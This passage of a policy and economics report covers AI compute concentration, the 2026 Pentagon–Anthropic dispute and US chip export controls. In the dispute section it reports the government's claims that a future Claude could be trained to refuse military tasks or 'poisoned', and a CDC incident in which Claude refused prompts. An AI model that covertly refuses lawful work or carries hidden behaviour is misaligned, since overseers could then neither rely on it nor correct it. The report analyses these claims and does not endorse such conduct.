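Patel's forecast, based partly on signed contracts, starts on the same path. He put the two developers' share of new compute at about 30 per cent in 2026 and 40 to 50 per cent in 2027. He expects them to control most of the world's usable computing power towards the end of 2028. If the illustration's first year is 2026, they would pass half a few months later, in early 2029. Newer chips do several times as much work for the same electricity, so a developer that gets half of the latest chips gains more computing power than its share of the electricity supply suggests.

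Small changes in the growth rates greatly affect how long the two developers' share takes to double. If their compute grew 3.5 times a year instead of four, doubling would take four and a half years. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in March 2025, expected the world's compute to grow only 2.25 times a year. At that rate, two developers whose compute still quadrupled every year would double their share in just over a year.

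Other buyers could slow the two developers by bidding up the price of compute. A megawatt of compute costs roughly $10 million to $15 million a year, and Patel said almost anyone can earn more than that by running an open-weight model. He thought the two developers would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to take 70 per cent of new compute in 2028. Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt, so it could afford to pay more than most rivals, but only while customers pay extra for its models. The two developers would lose some of that advantage if they held back their best models for safety reasons or if cheaper models became good enough. Customers have also reserved much of the world's existing compute under long contracts, and Google, Meta and Amazon may prefer to keep their machines for their own models.

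The two developers' share can't keep growing by a third a year, because it would pass 100 per cent after about five and a half years. Once they used most of the world's compute, they could grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI estimates that for their compute to keep quadrupling each year after that, AI capital spending would have to more than double every year, even with better chips. Spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1 per cent of world output. Three doublings would bring it to about $8 trillion.

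## One AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks

At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each used more compute than Anthropic, but Anthropic's Claude was the only frontier model on the classified networks of the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic had no promise of exclusivity, but it was the first frontier developer to get through the government's security approvals, and its rivals had not caught up when it and the department began a dispute over how the military could use the model. The department then needed about seven months to replace Claude.

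### How software gets onto a classified network

A classified network has no connection to the public internet, so an analyst can't send a question to a developer's servers. The developer has to supply a copy of its model to run inside the network, and the government first has to approve the company, the cloud and the model.

1. The company needs a clearance to work on classified projects. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting one at the Top Secret level, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).
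2. The model needs a cloud that is secure enough for the data. The Defense Information Systems Agency grades clouds by "impact level". Levels 4 and 5 allow sensitive but unclassified information, while the department's classified AI agreements cover levels 6 and 7. A developer can use a cloud that another company has already had approved. Oracle, for example, runs 10 cloud regions for the US government and its customers, as Edwards reported in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (2026).
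3. Each new version of a model needs its own tests. The department and the cloud company give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. The developer neither runs nor supervises these tests.

Even after a model passes, it can't read intelligence reports until an integrator connects it to them. Palantir, an American software company, operates the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Claude worked inside that system.

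The installed copy does not change, and an update means testing and installing a whole new version. Anthropic can't alter the copy, switch it off or see what the military asks it. The Pentagon was therefore in much the same position as a licensee that holds a model's weights and whose supplier can enforce its terms only through the contract.

### Why Claude was alone

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. By July 2025 four developers had Pentagon AI contracts: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic's contract ran for two years and was worth up to $200 million.

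None of these contracts made Anthropic the exclusive supplier. Any of the other three developers could have put a model on the classified networks once it had the approvals. But if approval took 18 months, a developer that applied on the day it won its contract would have received it in January 2027.

CNN's Valinsky, in *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*, described Claude as the only AI model on the classified network. Briefly's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* counted two large generative models there, but only Claude was at the frontier. Either way, the department had no comparable model there to switch to.

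Arthur's model of adoption has no such barrier, since both technologies are on sale from the first day. On the classified networks, rivals could not sell at all, however good their models were. Increasing returns then strengthened Anthropic's lead, as military staff learned to work with Claude and contractors built systems around it.

### The dispute over permitted uses

Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. By January 2026, the terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and fires without a human decision.

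In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. The department was pressing four developers to accept such terms, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

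Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address. More reliable models might therefore have ended the disagreement over weapons, but not the one over surveillance. Anthropic also said that removing the limits would contradict its founding purpose. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

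The department mainly argued that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had wanted the military to call them in real time if it needed an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues more generally that officials accountable to the public should make decisions about war, so that a company can't embed itself in military systems and keep a "private veto".

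The veto argument is strongest when a commander depends on one model and has no time to negotiate, and it fits this case less well. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to the operation, and Michael identified nothing that the company had done to stop it. The two limits were in the terms from the start, and the department had cleared the company while they were in force. Anthropic had not added them after the military came to depend on Claude, as a supplier does in the economists' account of hold-up. The department wanted to change the terms, although the same limits may have worried it more as it came to rely on the model.

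Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would name it a supply-chain risk, a label that until then had applied to companies tied to foreign adversaries, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied both that Claude endangered the armed forces and that they could not do without it.

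Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the military kept using Claude in the war.

The formal designation followed on 3 March. Two days later the department's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems within 180 days, by 1 September.

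### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two separate laws to exclude Anthropic, and the company challenged each in a different court.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, one judge | Federal appeals court, three judges |
| Law | Section 3252, passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
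| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March, and in August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that a company openly insisting on contract terms was not a saboteur under Section 3252.

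She gave heavy weight to the government's conduct. The department had recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before March 2026. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In his first court statement, he warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to installed models, the government argued instead that a future version might be "poisoned". It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

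Judge Lin left the department free to buy AI from whomever it liked, but she found the wider punishment unlawful, including Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from every company that works for the military. Anthropic had estimated, without being contradicted, that the measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars.

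In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law, which covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" the design or operation of a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had done so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that its motive didn't matter. The majority also rejected the First Amendment claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its views on regulation.

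Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was concerned with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not with an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being named a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

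#### Could Anthropic enforce its limits?

The wording of the two laws explains much of the split, but the judges also saw the facts differently. Judge Lin treated the limits on military use as purely contractual, because Anthropic could not enforce them on a model it had already delivered. Judge Katsas thought the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that a defence system might therefore "fail to engage" when needed.

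Both descriptions can be true at different times. Anthropic can't change an installed copy, but it decides how to train the next one. Whether the risk from that next model justified excluding the company depends on how well the department's tests would catch a model that refused orders. Every other developer also trains its own models, so the risk isn't unique to Anthropic, though the government could point out that Anthropic had prohibited some military uses.

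The evidence that Claude's limits had interfered with government work is thin. The government's briefs repeatedly cited an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude refused some prompts in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Judge Katsas wrote that restrictions had stopped Claude on more than one occasion.

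The government needed to win only one of the two cases to keep Claude out, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

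### What it cost to leave

Forecasts of how long the switch would take ranged from a few months to a year and a half.

| When (2026) | Who | Forecast or report |
|---|---|---|
| Late February | People familiar with the dispute | Three months or longer before the military had an equally powerful model |
| 27 February | Hegseth | No more than six months to remove Claude |
| 17 March | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer | More than a month to begin the move |
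| March | Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security | 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement |
| 10 September | Michael | About 90 per cent moved |
| 5 October | The department | Use has ended |

The forecasts differed partly because they covered different things. Saunders, quoted in Fine Day Radio's *Military resists Pentagon order to drop popular AI tool despite security concerns*, was talking about getting a new system certified. The three-month estimate in *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* came from people who also expected that operators would have to reconfigure the data they fed into their models. Stanley's estimate, in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), covered only the start of the transition away from the Anthropic products the military was using in Iran.

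Reports conflict on when the move was complete. Michael said in September that Palantir's work on Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). But in early October several people familiar with the matter, including former defence officials and contractors, told the BBC that the military had been using Claude as recently as the week before, for intelligence work and operations against Iran. Several sources described Claude as part of Maven. The department then told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products" (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

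Michael had reason to make the move look fast, while some contractors had reason to make it look hard. Both accounts could be partly right if Palantir had changed the model behind Maven's main functions while some units kept using Claude elsewhere. Even by the department's account, use of Claude ended about 220 days after Hegseth's announcement, more than five weeks after his six-month period ended.

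Staff reluctance, as well as technical obstacles, slowed the move away from Claude. Military users and contractors considered Claude better than the alternatives, and some delayed switching, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Others prepared to go back to Claude because they expected the two sides to settle. Expecting a settlement makes people less willing to switch, since they might have to rebuild their systems twice. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University, a former defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed these models "are not just plug and play".

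By September Michael was reporting the opposite preference. He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Neither report was based on a controlled test, and OpenAI had released better models in the six months between them, so users may have been right both times.

The conditions under which staff use a model can matter more than which model it is. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. Most of that difference probably came from the limits of GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified platform, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to their email.

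Switching was difficult but manageable. OpenAI needed at least 17 months to finish moving to Microsoft's cloud, whereas the Pentagon moved most of its classified AI work in under seven months while fighting a war. It did so because its leaders insisted and other developers had comparable models ready. A buyer with less money, or one that couldn't change the approval rules itself, would have found it harder to switch.

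### From one supplier to eight

On the morning of 1 May, the department announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks with seven companies: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Reflection, a start-up that Nvidia backs. Oracle joined later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). The department said it wanted a design "that prevents AI vendor lock" (Washington Technology, *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks*, 2026).

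The eight companies offer fewer than eight alternatives to Claude. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX make leading models, while Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly provide cloud services and Nvidia mainly provides chips. If the three leading model makers shared the work equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for frontier models on the classified networks would fall from 10,000 to about 3,300. The market would still be highly concentrated, but losing one supplier would no longer leave the department without a frontier model.

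Newer suppliers said the Pentagon had cut the time to get onto its secret and top-secret networks from 18 months or more to less than three months, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. If so, the Pentagon controlled most of the barrier that had protected Anthropic and could have lowered it at any time. By contrast, no buyer can quickly create a second maker of ASML's scanners.

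Approvals may be faster because applications used to spend most of the 18 months waiting for attention, in which case little is lost. Or the department may now check less, which the companies it lets in have no reason to complain about. Signing an agreement also doesn't mean a product is ready to use. ChatGPT reached the unclassified GenAI.mil platform only on 31 August, after months of security testing, as Tucker reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

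#### Satellite launches

The military had already opened up one market that its own approval process had limited to a single supplier. United Launch Alliance, which Boeing and Lockheed Martin formed in 2006, was the only company certified to launch the Pentagon's most important satellites until the Air Force certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket in May 2015. SpaceX had been flying cargo to the International Space Station since 2012, years before it could compete for these launches. In 2014 it sued the Air Force over a large order that United Launch Alliance had received without competition.

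Ten years after the certification, the Space Force divided its next 54 high-priority launches among three companies. SpaceX got 28, United Launch Alliance 19 and Blue Origin seven, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 4,100.

The launch market became more competitive because the Air Force added a rival and kept the incumbent. On its classified networks, the Pentagon added several rivals and removed the incumbent, so it gained a choice of suppliers but lost the model many of its staff had preferred. The launch dispute was also simpler because United Launch Alliance did not try to limit what the satellites could do.

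### Who has more control with several suppliers?

Michael called the Pentagon's dependence on one model a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". He argued that the leader in AI can change every month or even every week, and that the model the department had chosen might have fallen behind. This is persuasive, since the department would have faced the same problem if Anthropic had gone bankrupt or stopped improving. But it doesn't justify the designation, because the department could have approved more suppliers and kept Claude, or let Anthropic's contract end.

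Seventeen former national security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, drew a different lesson in a brief supporting a rehearing. They argued that the government was punishing Anthropic over a disagreement about how customers use its product, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They expect other developers to avoid safeguards that the Pentagon might dislike. This is plausible but hard to test, since a company that drops a planned safeguard has little reason to announce it. They also cite the government's continuing interest in Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced cyber skills, as a sign of what it could lose by excluding the company.

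Having several suppliers gives the department more control. In February Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, but none of them had a frontier model on the classified networks, so acting on the threat took until the autumn. With three models already approved, the next such threat would be more credible.

Each supplier therefore has less control. Suppose each developer has an independent 80 per cent chance of insisting on a limit, and the department can use any developer that doesn't. With one developer, the limit holds 80 per cent of the time. With three, it holds only if all three insist, which happens 51 per cent of the time (0.8³), and with eight, 17 per cent. Developers could improve these odds by agreeing to refuse together, but such an agreement among competitors might break antitrust law. Hegseth's order of 9 January removes even this chance, because a developer that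 insists on a limit doesn't get a contract. The eight can still compete on quality, speed and price.

OpenAI may have kept some influence in another way. Hours after the department broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement, which reportedly included a technical "safety layer". Amodei called it "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. His opinion is weak evidence because he was a competitor who had just lost the business, but a safeguard would not constrain the department for long if the department could have it removed.

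Even as the sole supplier, Anthropic had less control than either side's arguments implied. It could not see how the military used Claude, so it would have learned of a breach of its terms only from a contractor, a leak or the department itself. It refused to change those terms for Claude and lost the department as a customer.

It is less clear whether the public gains control. Having several suppliers protects the public against the failure of any one model. But under "all lawful uses" the law is the only outside limit on what the military does with AI, and adding suppliers does not address Amodei's complaint that the law on surveillance is out of date. Anthropic's limits were a weak substitute for an updated law, because a private company wrote them and could change them without asking anyone. If Congress prohibited mass surveillance of Americans with AI, the ban would apply to any model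 the department used, and inspectors and judges with security clearances could check the classified uses that suppliers never see.

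## Controlling compute through its few suppliers

Governments have tried to control who has advanced AI by controlling who has the chips, because chips are easier to monitor than the use of AI models. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it in private, but frontier developers need tens of thousands of chips and get them from a few companies. The United States has gone furthest, mainly through export licences.

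### Why chips are easier to govern than models

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for this approach. Building an AI system takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and a government can't take back a file that has spread. Compute consists of machines, and the paper argues that four properties make it easier to control.

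Compute is detectable, because thousands of chips working together fill a large data centre and use a lot of electricity. It is excludable, meaning that a supplier or government can keep a chip from a particular buyer. It is quantifiable, because chips have rated speeds that a regulator can add up. A few companies also dominate several steps in making the chips.

The first three properties would hold whether Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market or 20, but the last depends on competition. When there are few suppliers, a government can instruct five companies instead of five hundred, and a buyer those companies turn away cannot buy elsewhere.

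Sastry and colleagues describe three ways a government could use this control. It could track who is building what, for example through an international register of chips. It could steer compute towards uses or countries it wants to help. It could also enforce rules, for instance by requiring several parties to approve a risky training run or by limiting how many chips a buyer can connect. The paper's 19 contributors disagree about which of these measures are desirable, and some of the technology still needs basic research.

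The paper also lists ways the approach could fail. Some dangerous specialised models need little compute. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result every year, 750 H100s would do after three years what takes 6,000 today, so a fixed limit would soon let through what it was meant to stop. Buyers may evade the controls or build their own supply chain. A government that succeeds in controlling compute would also hold a great deal of power, which is one reason the paper proposes exempting small-scale computing and reviewing the controls regularly.

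### Power from dependence

The idea that a country can use its suppliers' position for political ends is much older than AI. In 1945, Albert Hirschman explained how a large state could steer trade towards smaller partners and then exploit their dependence. If a small country sends half its exports to a large neighbour that could buy the same goods elsewhere for slightly more, ending the trade would hurt the small country far more than the large one. The large country can therefore demand concessions without closing the border.

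Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in 2019, in Akimitsu's summary, that a state with authority over a global network's central points can deny its adversaries access (the chokepoint effect) or collect information from what passes through (the panopticon effect). US chip rules do both by requiring licences for some buyers and monthly reports on others.

A supplier's threat to cut off a buyer is stronger when the buyer's next-best option is worse. If an AI company earns $100 million a year using Nvidia's chips and could earn $40 million using the best alternative, it would give up as much as $60 million a year to keep its supply. If the alternative improves enough for the company to earn $85 million, it would give up at most $15 million a year.

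### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences. Before shipping an accelerator, the exporter goes through several steps:

1. It checks the chip's rated performance. An H100 scores about 16,000 on the scale that BIS uses. In 2023 BIS added a second test, performance density, to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023).
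2. It checks where the buyer is and where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany counts as Chinese.
3. If the rules require a licence, it applies to BIS, which may presume approval, presume refusal or judge each case on its merits.
4. If BIS approves, the exporter and buyer must meet any conditions attached.

TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, but US controls can still cover them because the foreign direct product rule extends those controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology.

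The main rules in late November 2026 were as follows:

| Buyer of advanced accelerators | US requirement |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies | A licence. BIS judges the H200 and similar chips case by case and presumes refusal for better ones |
| Data centres anywhere that give a Chinese company access to more than about 750 H100s | A licence, case by case |
| Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | A licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the seller files monthly reports |
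| The UAE government, and eight US companies operating in the UAE | None |
| G42 and its affiliate Core42, in the UAE | None until 6 April 2027 |
| Other companies in the UAE | A licence, or a place on the approved list |
| Buyers in Saudi Arabia, including Humain | A licence |

### What China could buy, and what arrived

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is now two generations behind its best chips, and BIS changed its rules the following month. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and at most one chip could go to China or Macau for every two that went to US customers for domestic use. An independent US laboratory also had to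 test the chips.

Sending the chips through the United States let the government collect a 25 per cent import tariff on them. If the tariff had applied to all $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in its October quarter, it would have raised about $600 million. This revenue gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that it restricts on security grounds, though the sum is small relative to the US budget.

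From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked permission to send 3.4 million H200s and AMD MI325Xs to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Chinese companies owned the equivalent of about a million H100s at the end of 2025, so the approved chips would have nearly doubled China's computing power.

Few H200s reached the mainland, because Beijing was also restricting imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. Beijing required each company to keep most of its US-approved allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China. By November about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia's $2.4 billion in H200 sales would pay for only 120,000 chips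 at $20,000 each, so either Nvidia had not yet sold most of the chips in Hong Kong or the estimate is too high.

On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments but gave no reason. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* also reports that Nvidia had earlier sought permission to sell its newer Blackwell chips to China, but the administration never gave it.

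### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips as controls on China tightened. In October 2023, BIS banned exporting chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether renting out the chips counted.

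BIS has not treated cloud computing as an export, but the proposed Remote Access Security Act would let it license remote access to controlled chips and punish violations (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026. The Senate version, sponsored by two Republicans and two Democrats, had not passed by mid-November.

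On 16 November BIS issued a new rule without waiting for Congress. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that will provide a Chinese company, or one from certain other countries, with computing power of more than 12 million points on the BIS performance scale. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 H100s. The rule counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder to assemble a big cluster from small rentals. Systems that only recommend products or videos can qualify for an exemption. Chips already installed can also fall under the rule if their owner starts renting them out this way, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

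The rule makes the Act less urgent but still useful. BIS regulates such rentals through its authority over the chips, and it maintains that the 2023 rule prohibited them all along. A company could challenge that interpretation in court, whereas the Act would give BIS explicit power over the rental service itself.

Nvidia told customers that it would not sell to any that rent more than half their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. An operator with 100,000 GPUs could have rented 49,000 to Chinese companies and stayed within Nvidia's limit, but would have far exceeded the government's.

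The investment bank Jefferies thinks the new rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Licensed sales to China were running at about $10 billion a year. Some of the projected loss would come from the new licensing requirements in the five named countries, but the comparison suggests that Chinese companies got much more compute by renting than through licensed purchases. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, expects no loss of revenue because other customers are waiting for the chips.

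### The first licensees in the Gulf

A government can create a first mover by licensing one company in a region while the others wait. That company can then build data centres and sign customers before anyone else has chips. The Pentagon's security approvals gave Anthropic a similar head start on classified networks.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip sales to Abu Dhabi's G42 and to Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each could receive the computing power of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors, according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish.

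In Saudi Arabia, negotiators discussed how to store the chips and who could have access to them, and the United States prohibited Chinese equipment in the data centres, according to Al Majalla's *Buying a brain*. G42 said in February that it would develop a system to track its chips cryptographically and verify their users. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI* (Combs, 2026) reports that a US official told Congress this could give American policymakers "total transparency" about whether anyone was using the chips improperly. Sastry and colleagues had this kind of visibility in mind, but G42 was acting voluntarily and had only announced a plan.

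The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publish its requirements so that companies would know what to invest in. Keeping the requirements secret also protects the first licensees, because competitors can't prepare to meet them.

#### Better terms for the UAE

In July 2026 the United States removed the licence requirement for the UAE's government agencies, for G42 and Core42, and for Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. G42 and Core42 will lose this exemption on 6 April 2027 unless they have become US companies or BIS has approved them again by then, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). People familiar with the talks said G42 plans to become an American company with mostly American investors. This would give the United States direct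 authority over a company it can now influence mainly by withholding chips.

The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to match its own AI investments with investments in US data centres. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's support for the US campaign against Iran as a reason for easing the controls. The UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes there, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips*.

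The article also describes a possible conflict of interest. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national-security adviser, controls G42. Four days before President Trump's second inauguration, he and others agreed to invest $500 million in a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. The White House denies any conflict. Whatever the motive, the decision involved more than G42's chip security, so other applicants can't assume that equally good security would be enough.

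#### What the licensees can offer or refuse

Humain has opened an AI cloud that serves Saudi government agencies and companies, using chips from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026). Adobe is moving some of its AI work there. In October Humain announced another 84 megawatts of capacity with Nvidia, of which 50 will go to an unnamed US customer, leaving about 40 per cent for other customers (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)).

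G42 is leading construction of a campus in Abu Dhabi with partners including OpenAI and Oracle. Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, close enough for fast responses, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* (2026).

The licensees' advantage is greatest in countries whose buyers still need their own licences. Egypt, Jordan, Kuwait and Pakistan were all on the 2023 list. BIS presumed approval for most such buyers, but licences could take months. A bank in Jordan could apply and wait, or rent compute from G42 or Humain immediately. Once it had moved its data and software there, it would have less reason to build its own data centre, even if BIS later approved its licence.

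G42's power to refuse customers is limited because it has approved competitors in the UAE. The country can reportedly import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. If G42 turned a customer away, one of the eight American companies could serve it. The July rule names no approved buyers for Saudi Arabia, so it is harder to tell what alternatives Humain's customers have. The November rule applies to data centres everywhere, so neither company can freely offer large amounts of compute to Chinese customers, and in that respect both enforce US policy in their region.

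### How denial creates competitors

Cutting off a buyer makes it more profitable for someone else to serve that buyer. Suppose Chinese companies spend $40 billion a year on accelerators, and a domestic supplier would have to spend $20 billion to develop chips and software and would keep a quarter of its sales as profit. If Nvidia can sell freely, the domestic supplier might win 10 per cent of the market and earn $1 billion a year, taking 20 years to recover its investment. If Nvidia can't sell at all and the domestic supplier wins 80 per cent, it earns $8 billion a year and recovers its investment in two and a half years. It also gains more experience because it makes more chips.

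Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power in the year to April 2026, at least by rated performance. Epoch AI attributes this to the pause in Nvidia's official exports after the United States tightened controls on the H20, a chip that Nvidia could until then sell in China. Rated performance is a weak indicator of how well the chips work in practice. But fewer Chinese companies now depend on Nvidia, so a threat to cut off its chips carries less weight.

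Huawei has not closed the gap with the rest of the world. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had fallen. That figure leaves out smuggled and rented chips, and rentals are probably the larger unknown. Huawei took first place in China after the market there had lost much of its foreign supply, but in the second quarter of 2026 its chips still made up only about 3 per cent of new computing power worldwide.

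The controls have therefore weakened American leverage over Chinese buyers while helping to keep China's total compute small. Whether they succeeded depends on which result matters more. To win concessions, the United States has to keep selling so that Chinese buyers stay dependent, but restricting sales to slow China down creates customers for Huawei.

Beijing has also helped Huawei. After Washington agreed to the sale of H200s, the Chinese government held them up in Hong Kong, which reserved customers for domestic chipmakers. Some buyers would probably have switched to domestic chips even without US controls.

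### Selling to China or holding back

Supporters of tight controls can point to China's small share of compute. They also argue that chips are scarce, so selling them to China can leave fewer for American developers. The licence records strengthen their case, because 272,000 of the 879,000 approvals, or 31 per cent, went to Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether the department had done a serious security review. A listed company would not necessarily use these chips for military purposes, but checking how Tencent uses 150,000 chips inside China would be very difficult.

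Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said in April that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argued in January that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". If Chinese programmers keep writing for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, they are less likely to improve Huawei's software. Sales in China also help pay for Nvidia's next chips.

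The history of gallium supports this argument, since cheap Chinese supplies drove out foreign producers that a ban would have kept in business. But those producers' governments let them close, whereas China is determined to keep its chipmakers. Its refusal to let in most H200s suggests that American companies could not drive Huawei out of business with lower prices even if Washington let them try.

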